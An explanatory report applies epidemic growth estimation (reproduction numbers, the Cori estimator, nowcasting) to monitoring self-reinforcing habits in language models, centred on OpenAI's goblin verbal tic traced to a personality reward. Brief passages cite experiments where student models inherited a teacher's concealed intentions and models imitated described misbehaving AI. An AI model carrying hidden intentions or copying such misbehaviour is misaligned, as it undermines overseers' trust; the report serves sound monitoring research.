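# Early Warning for Self-Reinforcing Model Behaviours Using Epidemic Growth Estimation

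## How can a model's habit reinforce itself through training?

Early warning by epidemic growth estimation means tracking a language model's habits the way a public health agency tracks an infection. It involves counting cases, allowing for those reported late or not at all, and estimating whether the total is growing and how fast. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It picks up habits in training, and some can strengthen from one round of training to the next because developers train models partly on text that models wrote. Epidemiologists describe the self-sustaining growth of an infection with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Whether a model's habit has a comparable number depends on how the training works.

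A *behaviour* is a recognisable tendency in a model's outputs, anything from a pet phrase to cheating on tests. Its *prevalence* is the share of the model's responses, on a stated set of prompts, that show it. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would be labelled as possible harassment, on the mix of conversations users had been having with the previous model. The estimate appears in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model in April.

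### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model very large collections of text and adjust it to predict that text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the model to imitate example responses. In preference training, a human or machine judge compares responses, and the developer pushes the model towards the kind that the judge scores higher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded rollouts more likely.

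Preference training and reinforcement learning overlap. In the standard method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ranking. They then train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. So the model's own text enters its training at the ranking step, before reinforcement learning begins. Companies repeat this process many times, collecting new preference data and updating the reward model as they go.

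Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training. A behaviour must already appear occasionally, usually because people write that way, before a reward can favour it.

### Three loops

The shortest loop occurs within a single reinforcement learning run and doesn't require anyone to save or reuse text. The model produces a batch of rollouts, and a few contain some quirk. If the scoring rule happens to favour those few, the next update makes the quirk slightly more common, so the next batch contains more examples of it to reinforce.

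A second loop runs between model generations. A generation is one full cycle of training a model, releasing or sampling it, and training its successor. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes the usual route, in which a company runs its model on problems with checkable answers and mixes the successful answers or reasoning into the training data of later models. Forethought thinks almost all current models probably learn from some kind of synthetic data. It cites experiments that suggest the old model's character can carry over through these texts, even though the company selects them for being correct. In these experiments, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, a fondness for some target passed to the student through answers that filtering models had screened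 for that fondness.

A habit can also enter the second loop in other ways. When a model is the judge in preference training, its own biases may pass into the data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) adds a stage of training on self-generated data before reinforcement learning. Some model text also enters the training data without the developer's knowledge. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT* (September 2026), people OpenAI had hired to review and improve its models' responses had been using AI on the job.

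In the third loop, people publish what models write, and developers collect public text for the next round of pretraining. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Kobak and colleagues, which tracked the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Writing *about* models may matter too. Forethought points to experiments in which models were exposed to descriptions of badly behaved AI systems and then behaved similarly, although later training removed most of the effect. This loop should be the slowest and most diluted of the three, since any one model's text reaches the next corpus mixed with human writing and its competitors' output.

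### The goblins

In 2025 and 2026, a habit of filling metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures grew in OpenAI's models. It grew through at least the first of these loops and, by the company's account, through the second. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes how this happened.

The words "gremlin" and "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT conversations before anyone at OpenAI counted them. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on the blog Ace Linguist, reports that a search of old chats found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o on 23 November 2024 and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. The blogger had taken the words for a deliberate imitation of Tumblr, a social network whose users like to call themselves gremlins. They appeared in casual conversation, but never when the blogger addressed OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in an authoritative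 voice.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics, which Wu and colleagues define as recurrent expressions only weakly tied to what the context requires. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

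OpenAI recalls that the prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many, which can still be rare if the starting level was low, and OpenAI has not published that level. Faults in a model usually come to light when a test score drops or a training metric jumps, and neither had happened. One "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming. By contrast, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 without needing a word count. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they complained so widely that, before the month ended, OpenAI's chief executive had promised a fix.

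In March 2026, users did notice how often GPT-5.4 used the word "goblin". On the forum Hacker News, pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported the word in over half of their conversations, including three times within four messages in one of them. OpenAI looked again and this time found the word concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", was instructed to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate per response was roughly 78 times the rate elsewhere in ChatGPT, whereas an internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

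The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. Its staff used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, and showed no preference or the opposite one in the rest. These percentages don't measure how strong the preference was. The result is consistent with a reward for playful style that creature metaphors happened to satisfy.

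The model also mentioned goblins in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions in both kinds of response during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

The strength of the transfer is harder to determine. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 shows goblin mentions rising by 3,881% (about fortyfold) in the Nerdy personality and 64% in the default one. Mentions rose by 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. These changes are far from proportional. The chart and the training curves can both be right, because the chart compares two released models while the curves follow samples taken during training,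 but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

OpenAI describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. Developers use model-generated rollouts as data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to produce the word.

The first three steps form the loop inside a reinforcement learning run, and the last two carry its output into further training. OpenAI had some evidence for the later steps. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But the company did not publish the number of examples or train a comparison model without them, so it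 remains unclear whether the habit reinforced itself or a continuing reward kept producing it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. Employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and the company responded with a written instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

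### Could the November count have justified action?

In November 2025, OpenAI had only one before-and-after comparison for each of two words and had not identified a cause. Vocabulary shifts with every new model, and a team that investigated every doubling of a rare word would have little time for other work. Forethought also expects habits that are easy to notice and narrow in scope to be fairly easy to train away once a developer decides to, which makes waiting less risky.

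The count could not have justified retraining a model, but it might well have justified the comparison of rollouts that OpenAI made a few months later. That comparison took little work and led OpenAI to the reward. If OpenAI had made it in November, GPT-5.5 might have started from clean data. OpenAI has not said when GPT-5.5's training began, so nobody outside the company can tell whether there was time. The strength of the 175% figure as statistical evidence is a separate question that depends on the counts behind it.

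The goblins also show that a warning "before the behaviour dominates" is an ambiguous goal. If dominating means appearing in more than half of all responses, the goblins never came close. Fewer than 4 in 100 ChatGPT responses contained one, assuming Nerdy responses averaged no more than one goblin each. Yet pants2 was seeing them in most conversations. Both can be true, partly because users differ and partly because conversations contain many responses. If each response has an independent 7% chance of containing the word, about half of all ten-response conversations will contain it.

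Prevalence also depends on the prompts. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of trying to draw goblins out of the GPT series with short single questions. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten attempts when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When the models were asked for their favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", GPT-5.2 produced goblins most often, in eight of ten attempts. Meanwhile Arena, a site where the public compares models, posted a plot from its own traffic that supported the reports of creature words in the GPT models. *Goblin Mode* concluded that the failed attempts counted against preference training as the cause, but OpenAI's account then traced the habit to a reward, so testing on the wrong prompts had both missed the behaviour and pointed away from its origin.

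OpenAI could have used a better set of prompts. With GPT-5.4, it piloted a method for estimating, before release, how often a new model would misbehave on conversations that resemble real traffic, and it used the method again for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The published uses concern unsafe content and deception, but the same resampled responses could also be used to count creature words.

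For a developer, the date when the next model starts training may be a more useful threshold than a percentage. Once that model has begun training on data that carry the behaviour, the behaviour is harder to remove and the remedies are worse, as with the instruction in Codex. In the goblin case, that training began before OpenAI had traced the cause, when the great majority of ChatGPT's responses still didn't contain the word. A warning "before it dominates" would therefore have had to work on low counts, early enough for someone to find the cause before the training run began.

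## How do epidemiologists estimate growth from noisy counts?

OpenAI's 175% rise in mentions of "goblin" could be an increase from 4 to 11 or from 4,000 to 11,000. The growth is the same, but the smaller increase could plausibly be due to chance. Epidemiologists face this problem at the start of every outbreak, when counts are small, and they have standard ways to estimate growth and its uncertainty.

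In an invented outbreak, a health agency records 20 cases in one week, 30 in the next and 45 in the week after, so each count is 1.5 times the one before. The *growth rate*, r, is the proportional change in a count per unit of time. Epidemiologists usually measure it as the slope of the count's natural logarithm over time, because steady proportional growth then becomes a straight line. Here r is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41 per week. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by r, or about 1.7 weeks (12 days). The count is steady when r is zero and falls when r is negative.

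### From growth to a reproduction number

The growth rate alone doesn't reveal how many new infections each infection causes, because that also depends on how long each round of infection takes. The *renewal equation* connects the two:

expected new cases = R × (w₁ × cases one step ago + w₂ × cases two steps ago + …)

The weights come from the *generation interval*, the time between one infection and the infections it causes. w₁ is the probability that this time is one step, w₂ that it is two steps, and so on, so the weights add up to 1. The sum in brackets is the total infectiousness of everyone infected so far, and R is the number of new cases per unit of that infectiousness.

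If every infection in the invented outbreak passes on exactly one week later, the 30 cases caused the 45, and R is 45/30 = 1.5. If it takes two weeks, the 20 cases caused the 45, and R is 45/20 = 2.25. Each case of a slower infection has to cause more new cases to produce the same weekly growth. The three counts fit both values of R equally well, so epidemiologists have to get the generation interval from another source.

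The estimate of R depends on the shape of the generation-interval distribution as well as its mean. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) sets out the general relation between r and R. If every interval lasts exactly T, R equals e^(rT). If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, so that many are short and a few very long, R equals 1 + rT. With a mean of two weeks, the invented outbreak has an R of 2.25 by the first formula and 1.81 by the second.

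Whatever the generation interval's distribution, r is zero exactly when R is 1. A wrong generation interval therefore affects the estimated size of R more than the conclusion about whether cases are growing. In simulations reported in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, R_t* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020), assuming too long an interval pushed estimates of R away from 1, and assuming too short an interval pulled them towards 1. The errors were smallest when R was near 1.

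Health agencies rarely observe when infections occur, so they usually substitute the serial interval for the generation interval. The serial interval is the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in someone that person infected. The two intervals have the same mean but usually different spreads. The serial interval can also shorten during an outbreak, because isolating sick people prevents later transmissions.

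### Instantaneous and case reproduction numbers

When conditions change during an outbreak, "the average number of new cases that one case causes" can mean two things. The *instantaneous* reproduction number is how many people each infected person would infect, on average, if conditions stayed as they are today. The *case* reproduction number is how many people those infected today will infect, on average, given any later changes, such as school closures next week. *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) compares the difference to that between life expectancy and life span. A statistician can calculate life expectancy for 2013 from that year's death rates, but has to wait about a century to measure how long people born in 2013 lived.

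Their estimates for a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo show how far apart the two can peak. The case reproduction number peaked in the week ending on day 15, and the instantaneous one in the week ending on day 38. Both peaks describe the same burst of transmission, because the people who fell ill around day 15 caused the surge around day 38. Nobody could have calculated that on day 15.

Only the instantaneous reproduction number suits real-time use, because an unadjusted estimate of the case reproduction number is always too low near the end of the data, where many of the infections it should count haven't happened yet. Gostic and colleagues compared three common estimators on simulated outbreaks in which they knew the true R. They recommend the one by Cori and colleagues for near real-time work because it uses only past data and tracked even abrupt changes accurately. Their test was easier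 than real use, since every infection was observed immediately and the generation interval was known exactly.

### The estimator of Cori and colleagues

The method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for R before anyone looks at the counts, and updates it with the counts to give a *posterior*. The steps are:

1. For each time step, calculate the total infectiousness from past counts and the generation interval, as in the renewal equation.
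2. Assume that the new cases follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is R times that infectiousness. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean. A week with 45 expected cases will typically be off by about 7, the square root of 45.
3. Choose a window of recent time steps and assume that R stayed constant within it. The window slides forward as new counts come in.
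4. Choose a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, as the prior. Cori and colleagues used a shape of 1 and a scale of 5, which gives R a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.
5. Calculate the posterior. It is another gamma distribution. Its shape is the prior's shape plus all the cases in the window, and its rate is 1 divided by the prior's scale, plus all the infectiousness in the window. The mean is the shape divided by the rate.

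The last step needs no simulation. As a function of R, the Poisson probability of the counts is proportional to R^(cases) × e^(−R × infectiousness), and a gamma prior with shape a and scale b is proportional to R^(a−1) × e^(−R/b). Multiplying the two adds the exponents.

For the last week of the invented outbreak, with a one-week generation interval, the posterior has shape 1 + 45 = 46 and rate 1/5 + 30 = 30.2. Its mean is 1.52, and its central 95% runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. With a two-week interval, the rate falls to 20.2, the mean rises to 2.28, and the range becomes 1.7 to 3.0. Each range excludes the other's mean because the ranges account only for random variation in the counts, not for uncertainty about the generation interval.

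Users of the method can account for some of that doubt by averaging over many plausible intervals. When Cori and colleagues did so for the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore, the median R moved by 3% or less and the ranges around it widened. But Gostic and colleagues point out that if the assumed interval is wrong, widening the range around it does not move the central estimate towards the truth.

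Estimates are less reliable when counts are small. Suppose the agency had recorded 2 cases and then 3, which is again growth of one half. With a one-week interval, the posterior mean is 1.8 and the 95% range runs from 0.5 to 4.0. The probability that R exceeds 1 is about 82%, the same as under the prior, so the counts have not made growth more probable. A prior with a mean of 5 favours growth, so with scarce data it risks false alarms more than missed growth.

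The web appendix by Cori and colleagues gives the posterior's standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, as 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the prior's shape parameter and the number of cases in the window. With their prior, reducing this fraction to 30% requires 11 cases, 20% requires 24, and 10% requires 99. They advise waiting until the outbreak has produced at least 12 cases and lasted at least one window and one mean serial interval. In the small, slow Kosovo outbreak, this meant waiting as long as four weeks.

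### Smoothing trades noise for delay

A longer window contains more cases, so it gives a steadier estimate but responds more slowly to change. Using the last two weeks of the invented outbreak instead of one narrows the range for R from 1.1–2.0 to 1.2–1.9. If growth then stops and the fourth week brings 45 cases again, the one-week window immediately gives an R of about 1.0, while the two-week window still gives 1.2. The two-week window would be just as slow to show the start of growth, which is a more serious fault in a warning system.

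Cori and colleagues tried four window lengths on the Baltimore data. Daily estimates were so erratic that it was hard to see any trend. Four-week windows gave smooth curves and narrow ranges but delayed the date on which R fell below 1. They chose one week as a good compromise. With that window, R fell below 1 on day 43, three days after the city introduced social distancing.

They also date each estimate to the last day of its window. Gostic and colleagues prefer the middle day, because an estimate made from a week of data describes the whole week rather than just its final day. This leaves no estimate for the most recent half-window. Gostic and colleagues also suggest choosing the window length by how well the resulting estimates predict the next counts.

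Counts can also be too infrequent, as when agencies report weekly but infections pass on within days. EpiEstim, the software for the Cori method, needs the counts and the serial interval on the same time scale. In *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) added a procedure that reconstructs daily counts from the weekly totals before estimating R.

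### What happens when cases go uncounted

No agency finds every case. If it always finds the same share, the missed cases don't bias its estimate of R, because the share applies to both new and past cases and cancels out. Half of 45 divided by half of 30 is still 1.5. Cori and colleagues simulated outbreaks with constant reporting rates from 20% to 100% and got similar average estimates at every rate, though the estimates were less precise at lower rates. They cite polio, where an early version of the method worked on data in which only about 1 in 200 infections caused symptoms.

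Estimates of R are biased when the share of infections detected changes over time. Suppose 60 people are infected every week, and the agency finds a third of them, then half, then three-quarters as testing expands. It records 20, 30 and 45 cases. The outbreak isn't growing, but the estimator gives the same R of 1.5, with the same narrow range, as it would if infections had risen by half each week. Gostic and colleagues note that the availability of tests, the criteria for testing and people's interest in getting tested all changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. A more elaborate estimator doesn't help unless someone has measured the change in detection, so they recommend surveillance with a fixed testing protocol.

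Even when an agency detects a constant share of infections, the estimated range for R can be too narrow. The estimator treats the past cases as exact and allows for chance only in the new ones, but when the agency detects a small fraction of infections, both counts are samples. Allowing for chance in the 30 past cases as well as the 45 new ones widens the range from 1.1–2.0 to roughly 0.9–2.4, which includes 1, so the counts no longer clearly show growth. Gostic and colleagues warn about this false precision.

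Users also need to mark imported cases, because the estimator otherwise attributes them to earlier cases in the data.

### When a few cases cause most infections

The Poisson assumption also fails when a few people infect many others and most infect nobody, because counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Epidemiologists call this *overdispersion*. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, R peaked at 12.2 in the third week and again at 2.6 at the end of the sixth, and Cori and colleagues note that both peaks coincided with known superspreading events. The 12.2 is an average raised by a handful of patients, not the number of people a typical patient was infecting.

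Overdispersion can make the estimate of R too uncertain to support a warning. If the variance of the weekly count in the invented outbreak were five times its mean, the standard deviation around 45 would be 15 instead of 7, and the range for R would stretch from about 0.5 to 2.5. The best estimate would still be 1.5, but the data would no longer rule out decline.

In *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) reran the Cori method on German COVID-19 data with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread of the counts. The uncertainty ranges became considerably wider. With the Poisson distribution, they had been so narrow that they were hard to tell from the central line on a graph. The test does not isolate superspreading, because irregular reporting also scatters the counts,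 but the width of the range matters more than its cause to someone who has to act on the estimate.

### Why estimates disagree

On 27 October 2020, the governor of Bavaria cited an R of 0.57 for the state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, had published 0.9 for the same day, but the governor had taken his figure from a different research centre.

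Brockhaus and colleagues examined eight teams that regularly published R for Germany. The teams' estimates differed from one another by 0.15 on average, when most values lay between 0.75 and 1.25. When Brockhaus and colleagues reran the methods with the same data, window and generation interval, and aligned the results in time, no pair of methods differed by more than 0.07 on average. The window and the generation interval affected the results most, each more than the choice of statistical method did. The teams had assumed mean generation intervals from 3.6 to 10.3 days for the same disease.

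They also compared each team's real-time estimates with the same team's estimates for the same dates, made 70 days later. One team used EpiEstim's default 95% ranges, which contained its later estimate only about a quarter of the time. Two other teams' ranges usually contained their later estimates, but were so wide that they almost always included 1, the threshold between growth and decline. For two of the teams, more than a third of the most recent estimates later crossed that threshold, though many of these reversals were tiny changes close to 1. Late reports caused some of the revisions, and correcting for them is a separate task. Agreement with a team's own later estimate is also a lenient test, since both estimates could be wrong.

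*A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2024 workshop of researchers and public health officials. It lists nine recently updated packages for estimating R in a single programming language. The packages handle dates and smoothing differently, often without clear documentation, and there is still no agreed measure for comparing their results. One proposal from the workshop is to score each method by how well it forecasts the next counts. Brockhaus and colleagues had already noted that forecasts can be accurate even when R is wrong, because errors in R and in the generation interval can cancel. In the invented outbreak, an R of 1.5 with a one-week interval predicts 1.5 × 45 = 67.5 cases for the fourth week, and an R of 2.25 with a two-week interval predicts the same number, 2.25 × 30 = 67.5.

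Simulated outbreaks allow estimates of R to be checked, because the true value is known. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, used six simulations to test a new method, ConvRt. It first estimates when the infections behind the reported cases occurred, then fits R as a smooth curve, with no prior. The main comparison was with EpiNow2, the Bayesian software behind the real-time influenza estimates of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In retrospective estimates from complete data, ConvRt had 15% to 68% less error than EpiNow2 on five of the simulations and tied on the sixth. EpiEstim, applied directly to the reported cases, did worse than both on all six because its estimates lagged behind R.

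The advantage was smaller for real-time estimates. On two simulated influenza seasons, ConvRt was slightly more accurate on one and EpiNow2 on the other, although ConvRt's ranges were better calibrated on both. ConvRt also took two or three seconds per estimate, compared with about 20 minutes for EpiNow2, so an analyst can try many smoothing settings and see whether the conclusion depends on them.

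When R jumps suddenly, ConvRt smooths the jump away and its uncertainty ranges miss the true value. Goldwasser and colleagues consider such jumps unlikely in real epidemics, where interventions tend to take effect gradually. This weakness would matter more when tracking model behaviour, because a developer who replaces one model with another can change a habit's prevalence overnight. Giving ConvRt the date of the change largely fixes the problem.

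### Is the growth rate more dependable than R?

Much of the disagreement comes from the generation interval, so some epidemiologists prefer the growth rate r, which can be estimated without one. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call r the speed of an epidemic and R its strength, and argue that their field has underrated speed. Aguiar, Bidaurrazaga Van-Dierdonck and Stollenwerk (2020), in *Reproduction ratio and growth rates*, similarly argue from their work on COVID-19 in the Basque Country that the growth rate follows directly from the data, while R depends heavily on the assumed recovery time. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, agree that growth rates are easier to estimate, but they don't think any single measure is enough to guide policy.

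Parag and colleagues object that estimating r takes more assumptions than it seems to. Raw daily counts are too noisy to give a reliable slope, so an analyst has to smooth them first, and the choice of smoothing is usually arbitrary. The renewal equation also smooths the counts by averaging past cases, but its weights come from the biology of the infection. If those weights are right, R is more informative than r, because an analyst can calculate r from R but needs a generation interval to do the reverse.

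If the generation-interval weights are wrong, growth rates are more reliable than R. Parag and colleagues simulated an epidemic with Ebola's generation interval, then estimated R using an interval one-third too short. The R estimates shifted noticeably, while the growth rates calculated from them stayed mostly stable.

The reproduction number and the growth rate have performed about equally well as alarms. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* (a 2023 study of Spain's first two pandemic years) compared both with plain case numbers. Both signalled most waves of hospital admissions and deaths several weeks before the case numbers did. The two should perform similarly, because they contain the same information as long as the generation interval stays constant. Neither shows whether the current level is high or low, so an alarm also needs the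 count itself.

When the generation interval is in doubt, r is the safer choice for deciding whether something is growing. Deciding how much to intervene requires R, because an agency has to prevent a share of infections equal to 1 − 1/R to stop an outbreak from growing. In the invented outbreak, with a growth rate of 0.41 per week, that share is 33% if the generation interval is one week and 56% if it is two.

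## What does nowcasting add, and when would a developer need it?

Suppose that in the invented outbreak of 20, 30 and 45 weekly cases, the health agency had received only 18 of the latest 45 reports when it estimated R. With a one-week generation interval, its estimate would be about 0.6 instead of 1.5. The 95% range would be 0.4 to 0.9, which would appear to rule out growth. The other 27 reports would arrive over the next few weeks, and the agency would then see that cases had been growing by half each week.

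Counts for the most recent dates are too low because some reports about those dates haven't arrived yet. This problem is called *right truncation*. It makes a steady series seem to fall at the end and can make a growing one seem to level off, so an early warning system could miss the growth it is meant to detect.

*Nowcasting* means estimating how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) point out in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* that it differs from forecasting because the events are in the past and only the reports are missing. Nowcasting doesn't help with events that nobody will ever report. Milando and colleagues list late and incomplete reporting as separate problems in estimating R.

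### The reporting triangle

A nowcast requires the date each event happened and the date someone reported it. With both, an analyst can arrange the counts in a *reporting triangle*, which has a row for each week of events and a column for each reporting delay. The invented triangle below counts conversations that led a user to complain about a chatbot's verbal habit, as of the end of week 4. Every complaint arrives in the same week as the conversation or in one of the next two.

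| Week of conversation | Complaints in same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | – | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | – | – | 40 | 100 |

Complaints are doubling every week, but the totals so far show a rise in week 3 and then no change, because some complaints from weeks 3 and 4 haven't arrived yet. Weeks 1 and 2 are complete and show the usual delays: 40% of complaints arrive in the same week, 40% a week later and 20% a week after that. So 80% of week 3's complaints and 40% of week 4's should have arrived by now, which gives estimated totals of 40/0.8 = 50 for week 3 and 40/0.4 = 100 for week 4.

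Insurers developed this kind of calculation, known as the chain ladder method, to estimate how much money to set aside for accidents that had happened but hadn't yet led to a claim. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted it for health agencies in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Their software estimates delays from both the complete and the incomplete rows. To get an uncertainty range, it repeats the nowcast for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and measures how far each result was from the final count.

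The range has to be wide when few reports have arrived. Chance would typically move the 40 reports for week 4 up or down by about 6. Dividing by 0.4 increases that to about 16 in the estimate of 100, whereas a complete count of 100 would vary by only about 10. Simple division also fails when no reports have arrived, because zero divided by any share is still zero. Johnson and colleagues include an adjustment for this case, which would matter for a rare behaviour.

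A developer who only wants to know whether complaints are growing could skip the nowcast and compare counts of the same age. The counts in the same-week column are 10, 10, 20 and 40, which shows the doubling.

### What if the delays change?

In week 5, another 100 conversations lead to complaints, so nothing has grown. But the company has just added a feedback button, and 60% of complaints now arrive in the same week. It receives 60 reports, divides by the old share of 40% and estimates 150. The estimate is 50% too high because reporting sped up. Comparing same-week counts would show the same false growth, since they rise from 40 to 60. If the same-week share had fallen to 20% instead, the company would have received 20 reports and estimated 50.

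Publicity could have the same effect as the button. Once people are joking online about a chatbot's goblins, a user who might have taken two weeks to complain may do so immediately.

A nowcast depends on three assumptions. Reporting delays have to be stable, or the analyst has to model how they change. Counts for old dates have to become complete eventually, because the analyst uses them to estimate the delays. Finally, the analyst has to know both when each event happened and when it was reported.

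Reporting delays often change during real outbreaks. *Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, where reporting patterns shifted as the conflict escalated and officials corrected old records. It estimates the delays from recent weeks only and compares windows of 3 to 11 weeks. Choosing the window involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as choosing the smoothing window for R.

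Wilsens and colleagues instead let the reporting probabilities depend on known features of each period, such as weekends and holidays. A developer could include the launch of a feedback button among these features, but that would help only after the developer had watched complaints arrive under the new system for a while. In the first week, the developer couldn't tell from a count of 60 reports alone whether there were more complaints or users were reporting them faster.

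### How well have nowcasts worked in real time?

Nowcasting is easier in hindsight, with clean data and known delays, than during an epidemic. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, tested nowcasts under real conditions. They registered their scoring plan in advance and collected nowcasts from eight teams every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Each nowcast estimated Germany's seven-day hospitalisation rate for that day and the 28 days before it.

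The delays were unusually long because officials counted each hospitalisation under the date when a local health authority had registered the positive test. If a patient went into hospital ten days after that date, the admission was added to the count for ten days earlier. The first published values contained only 50–60% of the hospitalisations eventually reported. This rose to about 85% after two weeks, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days.

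Germany nevertheless tied its restrictions to the first published values, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. These values included more than 75% of the final count in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. A first value of 3 therefore meant a final value below 4 in Bremen but above 6 in Saxony, which was past the second threshold. A developer who compares complaint counts from two products could make the same mistake if the counts are not equally complete.

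Most of the nowcasting models reduced the error by roughly 80% compared with using the uncorrected data, and the best one reduced it by about 90%, on a score that also took account of each model's stated uncertainty. Uncorrected data, which everyone knew were too low, are a weak standard, but the improvement was still large and didn't require an elaborate model. One team scaled up the recent counts by a factor learned from past data, much as in the triangle above, and narrowly had the best overall score across the German states. For the most recent week of national data, which matters most for a warning, the average of all the teams' nowcasts did best.

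The uncertainty ranges were less successful. A 95% range should contain the final value 95% of the time, but almost every model's ranges were too narrow. Coverage was worst for older dates, and some models' ranges contained only a few of the final values from four weeks back. Most teams had assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days, so they missed later reports. The best model allowed 84 days. This model and the simple scaling method had the most realistic ranges, and both based them on the errors of their own past nowcasts.

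The largest failures came when reporting changed suddenly. In November 2021, Saxony's overwhelmed hospitals reported more slowly, so most of the nowcasts were too low at the height of the crisis. In January 2022, Bremen removed a batch of hospitalisations from its records, and the nowcasts made just before that turned out too high. Reporting slowed over Easter, and the nowcasts were too low again. The best model's estimates were too high when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta, because it used confirmed infections as well as past hospitalisations and assumed that a constant share of infected people would need hospital care.

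Wolffram and colleagues treated the data of 8 August 2022 as final, but revisions continued, and most models scored worse against later versions. In retrospect, they would have preferred to count only the reports that arrive within a fixed time, such as 40 days. A developer could likewise define the target as complaints received within, say, 30 days of a conversation.

The German study measured how close the nowcasts came to the final counts. It didn't test whether anyone using them would have recognised a new wave sooner. However, Wolffram and colleagues show three dates on which the raw data seemed to be falling but the nowcasts showed the true trend.

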